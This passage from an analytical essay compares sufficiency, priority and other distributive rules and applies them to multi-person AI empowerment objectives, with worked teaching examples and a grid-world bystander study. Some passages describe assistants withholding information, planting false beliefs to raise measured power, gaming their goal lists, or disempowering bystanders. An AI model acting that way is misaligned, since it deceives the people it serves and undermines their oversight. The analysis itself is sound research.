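Each added threshold brings the sufficiency view closer to a smooth curve, and a version with ten thresholds, each with a slightly lower weight above it, would be hard to tell apart from the priority view. Even Shields's two crossing reasons amount to adding up a concave function of each person's level. The function bends at three bits and is straight after that, so transfers between people above the line make no difference. A prioritarian who used the same curve would agree about every ranking. Timmer would say that they still disagree about why, because sufficientarians think the range below the line matters for its own sake,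 while prioritarians regard it as one part of a continuous scale. That difference could matter in deciding where to put the bend, but it never changes how two given outcomes are ranked.

The rules that do differ from the priority view attract the strongest objections. Counting how many people have enough violates the Pigou–Dalton condition, since a transfer from someone at three bits to someone at one could leave nobody with enough. Giving absolute priority to people below the threshold violates continuity, because a tiny loss below it outweighs any gain above it. Susumu Cato and Hun Chung object to jumps of this kind. Basili and colleagues reply that where capability comes in a finite number of levels, there are no arbitrarily small changes, so every ranking counts as continuous. This answers the formal objection but not Arneson's, since a single step up can still take away a person's whole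 claim.

### Choosing the threshold by vote

If no argument identifies the right level, a group might vote on it. Basili and colleagues think most writers on sufficiency have neglected this step, although nobody can apply the rule without it. Members might exaggerate when they vote, since someone who favors a moderate standard might demand a very high one to pull the result upward.

One solution is for each member of the group to propose a complete standard, a set of combinations of capabilities that count as enough. If the group has an odd number of members, it can use simple majority rule, under which a combination is enough if most members' standards include it. Suppose the standards cover health and schooling, each with levels from 0 to 3. Maya proposes health 2 with schooling 1, Noor proposes health 1 with schooling 2, and Omar proposes health 3 with schooling 1.

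| Combination | Maya | Noor | Omar | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health 2, schooling 1 | Enough | Not enough | Not enough | Not enough |
| Health 1, schooling 2 | Not enough | Enough | Not enough | Not enough |
| Health 2, schooling 2 | Enough | Enough | Not enough | Enough |
| Health 3, schooling 1 | Enough | Not enough | Enough | Enough |

The group's standard has two minimum combinations, health 2 with schooling 2 and health 3 with schooling 1. Extra health can therefore make up for less schooling, even though each member proposed a fixed minimum for each capability and allowed no such compensation. Voting separately on each capability would avoid this by taking the middle proposal for each, but Noor and Omar both consider the resulting combination, health 2 with schooling 1, inadequate.

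Under majority rule, nobody gains by misreporting if members' preferences are single-peaked. Preferences are single-peaked when each member has one favorite standard and never prefers a more distant standard to one that lies between it and the favorite. If Noor misreports her view of a combination, she can only move the group's verdict on it away from her own view. The result of reporting honestly therefore lies between her favorite and anything she could get by lying. Groups with an even number of members could give a president a second vote to break ties.

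Some members' preferences may not meet this condition. A member who thinks that a halfway standard would cost a great deal and help almost nobody might prefer either a generous standard or a minimal one to it, and she could then have a reason to lie about her preferences. The method also assumes that members can observe and verify people's capability levels, which is easier for years of schooling than for self-respect.

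People can vote honestly without voting impartially. Someone who prefers a low standard because she dislikes taxes has no reason to misreport her preference, and a majority who can walk may set the standard for mobility too low for people who cannot. A fair vote also requires that everyone already has enough political capability to take part, so a group cannot set the threshold for political capability by voting.

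### Groups that chose a floor

Small groups have had to choose a threshold in the laboratory. The political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer wanted to test Rawls's prediction that people who did not know their place in society would choose to make the worst-off as well off as possible. In their experiments (*Choosing Justice*, 1992), groups of students, usually five, discussed rules for distributing income and tried to agree unanimously on one. The researchers then randomly assigned each student a place in an income distribution that fitted the chosen rule, and paid the students accordingly.

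The students considered four main rules: maximize the lowest income (Rawls's rule), maximize the average, maximize the average while guaranteeing a floor, or maximize the average while limiting the gap between the highest and lowest incomes. Nearly four in five groups chose the average with a floor, and almost none chose Rawls's rule. In some versions the students first earned money by correcting spelling mistakes, and the researchers then redistributed it according to the chosen rule. The floor remained popular, and it did not reduce how much the students produced.

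Later studies support the finding in part. Lissowski, Tyszka and Okrasa (1991) found in *Principles of Distributive Justice* that Polish students also mostly chose to maximize the average with a floor. When Michelbach, Scott and colleagues (2003) asked people individually to judge distributions in *Doing Rawls Justice*, most weighed several principles, and a substantial minority put the worst-off first. *Judgments of Social Justice* (Mitchell, Tetlock and colleagues, 1993) reports that people judging imaginary societies showed more concern for the poorest where income depended little on effort. The popularity of the floor therefore depends partly on the setting and on how researchers pose the question.

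The floor rule is also very flexible, because groups had to choose the amount of money to set as the floor. A floor of zero gives the same result as maximizing the average, and the highest possible floor gives the same lowest income as Rawls's rule. Among the four options, a floor of one bit selects option 4 and a floor of two bits selects option 2. The main rules on offer did not include a weighted sum that favors the worse-off, so a student who wanted a compromise between the average and the lowest income would naturally have chosen a floor. The result is evidence against pure maximin and the plain average being popular, but it doesn't show whether students favored sufficiency or priority.

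The experiment is even less informative about capability. The students were choosing amounts of money, which the researchers could move freely from one person to another, and an extra dollar was worth about the same to each student. No group had to decide what to do about a member who needed three times the income to get around town, or one who could not reach the floor with any amount of money. The students also did not have to decide whether better health makes up for not having a vote. They did not know what their own incomes would be, so a floor may have appealed to them as insurance, and a person can want insurance against poverty without thinking that justice requires a threshold.

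## Which rule a several-person empowerment objective encodes

Someone who designs an AI assistant that affects several people chooses a distribution rule for them, usually as part of a formula, whereas the students in Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups chose their own.

Many proposals for helpful assistants have the assistant work out what its user wants and then do it. Because people's goals are hard to infer and they change, some researchers have instead tried assistants that make it easier for a person to reach many different goals. Such an assistant might unlock a door without knowing where the person is heading. The usual measure of this ability to reach different goals is empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv defined in 2005 as the largest amount of information, in bits, that a person's actions could carry about what happens next.

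Empowerment takes no account of whether anyone would want the results a person can bring about. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) shows that an assistant that maximizes empowerment can prefer a device with vast control over irrelevant things to one that lets a person reach every goal they might have. Earlier work also paid little attention to how empowerment is shared among people. According to *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025), earlier work on assisting people whose goals are unknown involved one assistant and one user, or treated other people as the user's adversaries.

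*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) proposes an objective that measures power by goals and combines the power of any number of people.

### From chances to a single score

Heitzig and Potham define a goal as a condition of the world that a person might want, such as being at the clinic. The assistant estimates the chance that the person would reach the goal if they pursued it, and multiplies that chance by a factor slightly below 1 for each step of delay. With a factor of 0.99, a goal that the person is certain to reach in ten steps scores 0.90. The estimate comes from a model of how people behave, including their mistakes, so a confusing control panel lowers it. Someone with a right to vote but no way to reach the polling station would score close to zero for voting.

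The scores for all of a person's possible goals then combine into individual power:

I = log₂ (C₁^ζ + C₂^ζ + …)

Each C is the score for one goal, and ζ (zeta) is a number above 1, which makes unreliable goals count for less. Heitzig and Potham suggest a value of 2, so eight goals that each have a 50 percent chance together count as much as two certain ones. Someone who can choose among k goals and reach any of them for certain has log₂ k bits, so I is a capability level like those in the four options.

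Finally, the levels of different people combine into aggregate power:

P = −log₂ (2^(−ξx₁) + 2^(−ξx₂) + … + 2^(−ξxₙ))

The sum in brackets is the Kolm–Pollak total from the discussion of priority, and the minus sign makes a lower total score higher. With ξ = 1, option 2 scores 0.91, options 1 and 3 score 0.42, and option 4 scores zero.

P describes a single moment. The assistant combines the scores of later moments into a long-term score, with less weight on distant moments and more on those where P is low. It also gives extra weight to worse possible futures. It tends to choose actions with higher long-term scores, but not always the highest, because Heitzig and Potham expect their measure to miss some aspects of power.

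An earlier version ranks distributions the same way. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) uses the effective number of goals a person can reach, X, which is 2 to the power of that person's level. It scores several people together as −(X₁^(−ξ) + X₂^(−ξ) + …)^η, with η (eta) above 1. Since X^(−ξ) equals 2^(−ξx), the sum in brackets is the same as in P. Heitzig and Potham chose this function in 2025 because economists commonly use ones like it, and they set ξ to 1. In 2026 they derived it from a list of axioms and left ξ open.

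### Priority under the name of inequality aversion

Heitzig and Potham's objective encodes the priority view, because ranking distributions by P is the same as ranking them by a sum of strictly concave functions of people's levels. This is true although they call the objective fair and use the economists' term "inequality aversion" for its parameter ξ.

By the decomposition theorem, the name does not affect the ranking, but it could mislead a designer who, for egalitarian reasons, wants the assistant to care about gaps. The assistant will narrow a gap when doing so helps the person at the bottom enough, but it gives no weight to the gap itself.

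The objective may also fail to capture the kind of inequality that worries relational egalitarians. Suppose A could stop B from doing anything, but would have a reason to do so under only a tenth of A's possible goals. The assistant averages over those goals when it estimates B's chances, so B's estimated chance of reaching each goal falls by 10 percent. With ζ at 2, this lowers B's score by only 0.3 bits, even though B is at A's mercy. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that they did not investigate people's ability to influence one another's power.

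### What the axioms exclude

Several of the axioms each exclude a rival rule.

P must be strictly increasing in each person's power. This excludes leveling down, since taking three bits from A in option 2 lowers the score from 0.91 to 0.42. P must also be continuous, which excludes leximin and counting the people who have enough.

The independence axiom is the same condition as separability, so it excludes both comparative fairness and the rule under which Rick's level could change the verdict on Able and Baker.

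An objective that satisfies the Pigou–Dalton condition cannot be indifferent to how capability is distributed above a threshold. With ξ at 1, P is roughly zero for (9,1,1) and 2 for (4,4,3), but a sufficientarian who accepts the negative thesis and thinks one bit is enough would consider the two equally good. Moving a bit from someone at level 12 to someone at level 10 also raises P, though only slightly if anyone else is much worse off.

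Heitzig and Potham's first axiom, individualism, makes P depend only on people's power at a given moment. Under the anonymity axiom, it also doesn't matter who has which level. Together they rule out holding people responsible for their past choices, since P is the same whether C gambled two bits away or lost them to an illness. The assistant could still have a practical reason to treat the gambler differently if its model predicts that bailing out gamblers leads to more gambling and less power later.

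These conditions explain why P adds up a function of each person's level, but many functions satisfy them. Heitzig and Potham narrow the choice with delay invariance, which requires the ranking to stay the same if everyone's chances of reaching their goals shrink by the same factor. Because power is a logarithm, shrinking everyone's chances this way lowers everyone's power by the same number of bits. With ζ at 2, halving all the chances lowers each person's power by two bits. Only three kinds of function keep their ranking after such a shift: x itself, which gives the plain sum of bits; 2^(ξx), which favors people who already have the most; and −2^(−ξx).

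Heitzig and Potham choose the third function by appealing either to Pigou–Dalton or to an axiom called limited trade-off, under which some losses to one person are so large that no gain to an equally powerful person can make up for them. Neither is needed, because another of their axioms, disempowerment focus, already rules out the other two functions. It says that adding a person with unlimited power leaves P unchanged. That person's term must then be zero, so the function has to rise toward zero as power grows, whereas the other two grow without limit. A reader who wants a plain sum of bits therefore has to reject disempowerment focus as well, although it does not at first seem to be about distribution.

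### Encoding a different rule

A designer who disagrees with the priority view could keep the first two steps of the calculation and replace the third.

| Rule | What replaces P | Main conditions it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | Total of everyone's bits | Pigou–Dalton, limited trade-off, disempowerment focus |
| Strict equality | Minus the total of pairwise differences | Strict increase, independence, disempowerment focus |
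| Sufficiency | Minus the total of squared shortfalls below a threshold | Strict increase, Pigou–Dalton above the threshold, delay invariance |
| Leximin | The ranking P approaches as ξ grows without limit | Continuity |
| Responsibility with priority | P, with each person's term multiplied by a weight for how they came to their position | Individualism, anonymity |

Sufficiency is closer to P than the length of its list suggests. Squared shortfall satisfies disempowerment focus, because anyone above the threshold adds nothing to the total. In P a person adds nothing only at an infinite level, as if the threshold were infinitely high. Delay invariance is harder for a sufficientarian to satisfy. With a threshold of one bit, options 2 and 4 tie because everyone has enough in both. If longer delays took a bit from everybody, the levels would be (4,1,1) and (8,0,0), and option 2 would be better.

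Heitzig and Potham's framework could supply some of the information the responsibility rule needs, because the assistant's description of the world can include past events. They already use that description to record the assistant's own past commitments. Someone would still have to write the function that turns a person's history into a weight, and luck egalitarians disagree about that function.

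### Moments and whole lives

Individualism and anonymity also make the assistant indifferent between a society where one person is always at the bottom and one where people take turns. Suppose there are two periods. In one future, A has one bit and B has three in both periods. In another, they swap levels after the first period. In either future, each period has one person with one bit and one with three, so the assistant ranks the two futures equally.

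Philosophers who discuss priority usually apply it to whole lives. Heitzig and Potham describe an alternative that calculates each person's lifetime power before combining across people. In the example, with no discounting, ξ at 2 and the other parameters at 1, turn-taking scores 0.36 and permanent inequality scores −0.09. If ξ is 1, the two futures tie again. They preferred to combine across people first, mostly for practical reasons. Combining across people first gives a score for each moment, which can serve as a reward when a developer trains the assistant, and it matches common practice in climate economics.

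### A person's last choice

Someone whose empowerment falls from one bit to zero has no choice left. Heitzig and Potham wanted their objective to protect people from this loss, and they prove exactly how much protection it gives.

Suppose one person falls from one bit to zero, while k others, who also start at one bit, gain as much as we like. Before the change, the k + 1 people each contribute 2^(−ξ), so the sum is (k + 1) × 2^(−ξ). Afterward, the person who lost the choice contributes 1, and the others contribute something above zero, however powerful they become. The change therefore always makes things worse if the first sum is at most 1, that is, if k is at most 2^ξ − 1.

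With ξ at 1, k is 1. Heitzig and Potham chose ξ = 1 in 2025 because no gain to a single other person can then make up for the loss, but gains to two other people still can. The sum starts at 1.5 and becomes 1 plus the two winners' terms, so it falls if each winner ends up with more than two bits. The assistant would then take away one person's only choice so that two others could choose among five outcomes instead of two.

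The protection against a single other person's gain is also limited, because it covers only the loss of the whole bit. If one person falls from one bit to a tenth of a bit and the other rises from one bit to four, the sum drops from 1 to 0.996, so P goes up. With ζ at 2, a tenth of a bit could mean that the person can be sure of one outcome and has about a 27 percent chance of another. Few people would say that person's choice between the two was intact.

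A higher ξ protects one person's last choice against gains to more people. The limit is three others when ξ is 2 and 1,023 when ξ is 10. Protecting that choice against gains to eight billion others takes a ξ of about 33. Each bit that separates two people then multiplies the relative weight on the worse-off one by 8.6 billion, which in practice is leximin. The average inequality aversion of about 3 that surveys found for income would correspond to a ξ of about 2, if people felt about options as they do about money.

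A high ξ also protects more than people's last choices. By delay invariance, the limit of 2^ξ − 1 holds at every level of power, provided everyone starts with equal power and one person loses one bit. In a world where eight billion people can each reach 1,024 outcomes, an assistant with ξ at 33 would refuse to cut one person to 512 outcomes even if everyone else gained unlimited power. A sufficientarian can say that the first bit is special and the tenth is not, but Heitzig and Potham's function cannot make that distinction among people who are equally well off.

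The Atkinson family, applied to bits with γ at 1 or more, gives zero bits a value of minus infinity, so no gain to any number of people makes up for one person losing their last choice. It allows trade-offs at higher levels. With γ at 2, for example, one person's rise from ten bits to twelve outweighs another's fall from ten to nine. A designer who used it would have to give up delay invariance. A worse problem is that a single person stuck at zero bits would give every option a score of minus infinity, so the assistant could no longer rank the options.

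Heitzig and Potham concede that some of their axioms may look extreme and give this result as an example. They defend it with the idea of minimal individual rights, taken from the economists Prasanta Pattanaik and Kotaro Suzumura. But the protection is better described as a heavy weight than as a right, because at ordinary values of ξ, large enough gains to a handful of others override it. It also disappears when someone else is worse off, since the assistant would always take one person's last bit if that moved another person from zero bits to more than one.

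### Counting bits or counting options

Yang and colleagues tested an assistant that maximizes the equally weighted sum of its user's empowerment and a bystander's. They note that choosing weights is not trivial, because there is no ground truth about whom to prioritize. Equal weights still give priority to the person with fewer options, because empowerment is measured in bits, which grow with the logarithm of the number of options, so an extra option adds more bits for that person.

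Suppose the user has 64 options and the bystander has four. In a plain sum of bits, a small increase in the bystander's options counts 16 times as much as an equal increase in the user's. Under P with ξ = 1, it counts 256 times as much.

| Objective | Relative weight of an extra option, at 4 options and at 64 |
|---|---|
| Sum of options | 1 to 1 |
| Sum of bits | 16 to 1 |
| P with ξ = 1 | 256 to 1 |

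A developer who maximizes the sum of several people's empowerment has therefore chosen a form of priority view over options, perhaps without intending to. Heitzig and Potham use the logarithm for a different reason. They require that a person's power in two unrelated, simultaneous situations add up, and only a logarithm does that. In 2025 they called the choice "somewhat arbitrary" because the formula for several people transforms the numbers again. They are right about the final ranking, but the second transformation also means that the strength of the priority can't be determined from the value of ξ alone.

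Heitzig and Potham illustrate their rule by counting options. With ξ at 1, taking one option from a person with 20 is acceptable if another person with 20 gains at least two, or if a person with 40 gains at least five.

The count depends on which goals the designer lists. If the list describes A's possible destinations by street and B's by city, A will seem to have far more power. Splitting every goal that A can reach into four versions, all of them reachable, adds two bits to A's level. With ξ at 1, A's term in the sum shrinks to a quarter, and so does the weight on A's next bit. Heitzig and Potham recognize that a list of goals can be distorted like this and that someone could manipulate it. They suggest deriving the goals from the assistant's model of the world by treating every possible state as a goal. That removes the separate list, but the count then depends on how detailed the model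 is.

Every goal on the list also counts equally, whether it is casting a vote or choosing a ringtone. Heitzig and Potham chose equal weights because they think a list of fundamental capabilities is difficult to compile. So a surplus of one kind of option always makes up for a shortage of another, and no value of ξ could reproduce Nussbaum's separate thresholds.

### Adding people

All the comparisons so far hold the population fixed. P behaves strangely when the number of people changes, because adding someone can lower the score even though nobody has lost anything. Three people with two bits each contribute 0.25 to the sum, which gives a score of 0.42. If a fourth person with two bits joins them, the sum is 1 and the score is zero. A fifth lowers the score to −0.32.

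Any newcomer with finite power also lowers the score, because everyone's term is above zero. Even someone with 20 bits, who can reach more than a million outcomes, lowers it slightly. P is highest when there are no people, since the sum is then zero and the score is infinite.

This follows from the disempowerment focus axiom, under which adding a person leaves the score unchanged only if that person has unlimited power. The axiom makes sense if P measures how much disempowerment there is in the world, and Heitzig and Potham say that P can be read as negative disempowerment. Similarly, there is more sickness when two people are sick than when one is, but we don't conclude that the second person should not exist. An assistant that maximizes P and can affect who exists would need a further instruction to avoid that conclusion.

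The score therefore depends heavily on who is counted in the sum. Suppose three people have two bits each and one dies. The score rises from 0.42 to 1 if the designer removes the dead person from the sum, but falls to −0.58 if that person stays in it with zero bits. Heitzig and Potham's examples point to the second approach, at least for related cases. In 2025 they considered a pill that puts its user into a permanent coma, and they kept that person in the calculation with a single reachable goal, which is zero bits. The assistant then hands over the pill only if it thinks the person is very unlikely to take it. Likewise, a birth lowers the score if the child enters the sum only then, but raises it if the child was already counted with zero bits.

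There are ways to change this without affecting any comparison between fixed groups. One is to divide the sum by the number of people, so that adding someone at the same level as everybody else makes no difference. The assistant would then have a reason to prefer a world without people at the bottom, even if that meant they were never born. Another is to sum 2^(−ξc) − 2^(−ξx) over people, where c is a level that the designer chooses. Adding a person then improves the total if they are above c and worsens it if they are below. Both changes give up disempowerment focus, and the second requires somebody to decide how much power makes it good to add a person, which is at least as hard as deciding how much is enough. Heitzig and Potham expect questions about population, and about who counts as human, to arise when people use the objective on a very large scale, but they do not propose an answer.

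Time raises a similar difficulty, because each further period in which people have finite power adds to the long-term sum and so lowers the score. An assistant that treated the end of the world as the point where the sum stops would count that ending as a benefit. The designer therefore has to model a catastrophe as a continuing state in which people have very low power. Heitzig and Potham do this in an example where a person can destroy the robot and the person's power is then reduced forever.

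### Caution on one person's behalf

P concerns outcomes that are certain. When ranking risky actions, the assistant gives extra weight to the worse possibilities, even when only one person is involved. For a single person at a single moment, the strength of this caution is the product of ξ and two further parameters, η for differences over time and ρ (rho) for uncertainty. If all three are 1, the assistant values an even chance of one bit or nine at just under two certain bits, although the average is five. It would therefore choose three certain bits over that gamble on someone's behalf, even if the person would rather gamble.

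This invites Otsuka and Voorhoeve's objection that a stranger who decides for one young woman, with nobody else's interests at stake, seems to have no reason to be more cautious than she is. Heitzig and Potham have a reply that is not available in her case, because Parfit allowed us to be cautious for people when we don't know what they want, and their assistant is designed never to know. But they chose that design, and the objection applies in full if a person has told the assistant which risks she is willing to take and it ignores her.

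Heitzig and Potham's axioms permit a form that would avoid part of the problem by scoring an uncertain future by its average. They decided against it because they want the assistant to reduce uncertainty. For one person at one moment, P is ξ times that person's level, so averaging would make the assistant risk-neutral about her bits. Suppose the woman is equally likely to be at one bit or at four, and the assistant can prepare to add one bit in only one of the two cases. The two plans would tie. If instead there are two people, one certain to be at one bit and the other at four, P is 1.68 if the assistant helps the worse-off person and 0.91 if it helps the other. Otsuka and Voorhoeve want these verdicts in their two cases.

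The agreement ends once the assistant's calculation includes anyone else. With ξ at 1 and a bystander who has three bits whatever happens, the average score is 1.92 if the assistant prepares for the woman's worse condition and 1.68 if it prepares for the milder one. Neither plan affects the bystander, yet including the bystander makes the assistant cautious about the woman. Separability therefore holds when outcomes are certain but fails when they are risky. To preserve it in both cases, a designer has to make η times ρ equal to 1, which makes the assistant cautious for one person by exactly as much as it favors the worse-off among several. An objective of this kind therefore can't both satisfy Otsuka and Voorhoeve and keep bystanders out of decisions that don't affect them.

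The parameter ζ encodes a different sort of caution. Because it is above 1, the assistant can increase a person's power by shifting probability from an unlikely goal to a likely one. By this measure, someone with an even chance of reaching each of two goals would have more power if one were certain and the other impossible. The objective favors moving power toward people who have less, but it also favors concentrating each person's chances on the goals they are already likely to reach.

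### One simulated person

The published evidence does not yet cover sharing power between people. Heitzig and Potham (2025) put a robot and one simulated person in a small grid, where a locked door stood between the person and a green square. The robot did not know that the person wanted to reach the square. It treated every open cell as a possible goal and learned by trial and error to increase the person's power. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, open the door and move out of the way.

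This supports the idea of helping someone without guessing their goal. It does not test how the rule weighs people against each other, because the grid has only one person. Changing ξ there would change only how cautious the robot was over time and under uncertainty.

The 2026 version contains proofs and worked examples but no experiments. Heitzig and Potham say that a companion paper will cover estimating the measures on a larger scale and testing the approach, and they call for an assessment with real people in settings where many agents interact. No test with several people seems to have appeared by early December 2026. In a paper published that November, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues again consider one robot and one person, and they do not claim that any of the measures they compare is a safe objective by itself. They mention a further manuscript on what an assistant would do if it maximized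 each measure, including how it could game the choice of its own list of goals.

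## What an assistant would do under each rule

Even without a test on several people, a reader can work out on paper what Heitzig and Potham's objective and the rival rules would each choose in a simple case. Suppose an AI assistant has ten hours to teach two people, Ines and Karl, who both start at zero bits. An hour of lessons adds one bit to Ines's capability and two bits to Karl's. If Ines gets t hours, she ends with t bits and Karl ends with 20 − 2t.

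### Ten hours, two people

| Rule | Hours for Ines | Hours for Karl | Final levels (Ines, Karl) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 0 | 10 | 0, 20 |
| Priority, ξ = 0.1 | 3.33 | 6.67 | 3.33, 13.33 |
| Priority, ξ = 1 | 6.33 | 3.67 | 6.33, 7.33 |
| Strict equality, leximin | 6.67 | 3.33 | 6.67, 6.67 |
| Sufficiency, threshold of 4 | 4 | 2 | 4, 4, with four hours left |
| Luck egalitarianism, slower rate unchosen | 6.67 | 3.33 | 6.67, 6.67 |
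| Luck egalitarianism, slower rate chosen | 5 | 5 | 5, 10 |

An assistant maximizing the sum would give Karl all ten hours, because moving an hour to Ines would gain one bit and lose two. Ines would get no hours even if Karl learned only one percent faster.

Strict equality gives Ines two hours for every hour Karl gets, but it does not require the assistant to teach anyone, since the two are already equal at zero. The designer would have to add an instruction to use all the hours. Leximin gives the same split without that instruction, because raising the lowest level always counts as an improvement.

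If four bits are enough, the assistant needs only six hours to bring both people to the threshold. How it uses the other four hours depends on the version of sufficiency. Crisp would let it maximize the total above the threshold, so Karl would end with 12 bits. Axelsen and Nielsen think justice requires nothing more at that point, so the assistant could teach either person or stop.

With a threshold of eight bits, Ines needs eight hours and Karl needs four, but the assistant has only ten, so only one of them can reach it. An assistant that counts how many people have enough could bring Karl to the threshold in four hours and then stop, since the remaining six can't bring Ines there. It could also bring Ines to the threshold and ignore Karl, because one person would have enough in either case. An assistant that considers the size of each shortfall would use all ten hours.

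| What the assistant minimizes | Final levels (Ines, Karl) |
|---|---|
| Total shortfall below 8 | 6, 8 |
| Total of squared shortfalls | 6.4, 7.2 |
| Largest shortfall | 6.67, 6.67 |

Luck egalitarians first ask why Ines gains half as much from an hour as Karl. If the reason is a learning disability or a bad school, they want the two to end at equal levels. If she knowingly skipped a preparatory course that would have let her learn as fast as Karl, they accept five hours each, because that split would have left the two equal had she taken the course, and the five-bit gap results from her own choice. If the course would have raised her rate only to 1.5 bits an hour, and the rest of the difference is bad luck, she gets 5.71 hours under the same test, and she ends with 5.71 bits and Karl with 8.57.

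### How far ahead priority lets the faster learner get

Under the priority view with ξ at 1, Karl finishes exactly one bit ahead. The assistant wants the lowest total of 2^(−ξx), where x is a person's level. A few minutes of teaching lower a person's term in proportion to 2^(−ξx) and to r, the number of bits the person gains per hour. At the best split, moving a few minutes from one person to the other makes no difference, so

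r₁ × 2^(−ξx₁) = r₂ × 2^(−ξx₂)

Taking logarithms gives the gap:

x₂ − x₁ = (1/ξ) log₂(r₂/r₁)

Karl's rate is twice Ines's, and the base-2 logarithm of 2 is 1, so the gap is 1/ξ bits. If ξ is 1, the assistant could teach Karl for half an hour, until he is one bit ahead, and then give Ines two minutes for every minute it gives Karl. At the end Karl can reach about 161 outcomes and Ines about 81.

The gap does not depend on the number of hours or on where Ines and Karl start, provided both of them get some time. With a hundred hours, their levels would be nearly equal, at 66.33 and 67.33, while maximizing the sum would give (0, 200). If Karl started twelve bits ahead, the assistant would teach only Ines, because ten hours would still leave her two bits behind him. If ξ is 0.05 or less, the formula allows a gap of at least 20 bits, so Karl gets every hour, as he does when the assistant maximizes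 the sum.

The Atkinson family of weights fixes the ratio between the levels instead of the difference. Karl ends with 2^(1/γ) times as many bits as Ines, where γ is the strength of the priority. When γ is 1, he has twice as many, so the assistant spends five hours with each of them and the levels are (5, 10). At this value of γ, the assistant splits its time equally whatever the two learning rates are. An observer could not tell whether it was following this version of the priority view, holding Ines responsible for skipping the course, or obeying an instruction to spend equal time on everyone.

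### When both people gain equally from resources

Heitzig and Potham consider an assistant that divides a resource, such as money, between two people, each of whom gets f(m) bits of power from m units. Under their objective, the assistant would generally split the resource equally. It would split it unequally only if f rises so steeply that the curve 2^(−ξf(m)) stops being convex.

On a convex falling curve, each further unit lowers a person's term by less than the one before, so moving a unit from the person with more to the person with less always lowers the total. The curve is convex if f is a straight line, as Heitzig and Potham think it might be for money that people use to pay others to make choices for them. It is also convex if f flattens out, or even gets somewhat steeper, as m grows.

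A return is too steep, for example, when a qualification takes eight hours of lessons and adds three bits only on completion. Five hours each would leave both people at zero, and with ξ at 1 the total of 2^(−x) would be 2. Giving one person eight hours lowers the total to 1.125, so the assistant picks one of them, much as Frankfurt would save eight people out of ten.

If both people start at zero, the assistant will not give everything to one of them when half the resource is enough to give each person 1/ξ bits. Giving everything to one person makes the total more than 1, because the person who gets nothing contributes 1 and the other contributes something above zero. An equal split brings the total to 1 or less, and a lower total is better. When ξ is 1, the threshold is one bit each. Raising ξ lowers the threshold, which fits Heitzig and Potham's remark in 2025 that larger values make the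 split more equal.

The same objective that splits money equally between two similar people gives Ines nearly twice as much time as Karl, because they turn hours into capability at different rates. Sen's case for measuring capability rests on how often people differ in this way, so the result does not mean that people get equal hours in general.

### Side effects

An assistant that followed one of these rules would face many choices besides how to divide lessons. Suppose Ines and Karl have both reached 6.67 bits, and the assistant learns of a free evening class that would add two bits to Karl's level and nothing to Ines's. Under strict equality, the assistant has a reason not to tell him. Philosophers disagree about whether leveling down is good in any respect. An assistant that controls what people find out could block someone's gains without taking anything away, and that person might never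 notice.

The priority view gives the assistant no reason to hide the class, since any gain improves the score. Heitzig and Potham list other worrying incentives. Their assistant might give people false beliefs about how others will behave, if correct beliefs would leave them less able to reach their goals. This could happen in a dilemma where everyone would do better by cooperating but nobody expects the others to. The assistant might also move power from one person to another when that raises the aggregate. Heitzig and Potham doubt that these effects are clearly undesirable, because they occur only when total power, as they measure it, goes up. Someone the assistant had deceived could reasonably object to that measure.

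The rules differ greatly in how they treat people who are hard to help. Suppose a severe illness cuts Ines's gain to a hundredth of a bit per hour, while Karl still gains two.

| Rule | Hours for Ines | Final levels (Ines, Karl) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 0 | 0, 20 |
| Counting heads, threshold of 4 | 0 | 0, 4, with eight hours left |
| Priority, ξ = 1 | 6.15 | 0.06, 7.70 |
| Leximin | 9.95 | 0.10, 0.10 |

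The sum and the head count both give Ines no time. Leximin gives her almost all of it, and Karl ends up with hardly any more choice than she has. Here, the priority view with ξ at 1 leaves Karl more than 12 bits worse off to gain Ines 0.06, though it looks moderate in the original example. Karl's rate is 200 times hers, so under the gap formula the assistant lets him get 7.64 bits ahead, and after that nearly every hour goes to her. She would get nothing if ξ were below about 0.38, or if the assistant had to teach ten people like Karl, because bringing them all that far ahead would take 38 hours.

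An assistant that follows a sufficiency rule can also neglect people who have enough. If the threshold is four bits and both learners have reached it, Karl might ask for one more hour, which would take him from 16 reachable outcomes to 64. Even with four hours to spare, the assistant has no distributive reason to agree if its version of the rule doesn't cover people above the threshold. A designer can fix this by adding a second aim, such as maximizing the total once everybody has enough, but then most of what the assistant does for people above the threshold will depend on that second aim.

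Under luck egalitarianism, the assistant has to find out whether Ines skipped the preparatory course to go on holiday or to look after a sick parent. Anderson objected to intrusive judgments of this kind. An assistant that reads a person's messages and calendar could make more of them than any official without asking embarrassing questions, which makes the intrusion less visible but no smaller. Roemer's method of ranking people within groups would avoid the intrusion, but it would treat Ines as a typical member of her group.

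Every rule that adjusts hours to learning rates gives people a reason to misstate those rates. If Karl pretends to learn as slowly as Ines, the priority view and strict equality both give him five hours. He ends with ten bits, and Ines drops to five. Under the sum rule, people gain by exaggerating how fast they learn. Equal time gives no reason for either lie because it ignores how much people gain.

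### One user and one bystander

Most assistants don't follow any of these rules, because they serve one person. If only Karl or only Ines were the user, that person would get all ten hours and the other would get none. The assistant's objective doesn't include bystanders, the people it affects but does not serve.

Yang and colleagues used a simulation to study what happens to bystanders. Each world is a five-by-five grid containing walls, boxes, a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander each walk toward a goal square and earn a point on reaching it, after which a new goal appears elsewhere. Boxes can block their way, and the assistant can move the boxes.

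The researchers measured each person's empowerment by how much their next move reveals about where they will be three steps later. Someone who ends up in the same place whatever they do has no empowerment. The researchers trained the assistant to benefit only the user, then compared the bystander's empowerment over the whole run with its value when the assistant acted at random. If it was lower with the trained assistant, they counted the bystander as disempowered.

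They generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four sets of abilities, and trained two kinds of assistant. One maximized the user's empowerment, and the other worked out the user's goal and helped the user reach it. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost influence.

| What the assistant can do | Maximizes the user's empowerment | Pursues the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
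| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

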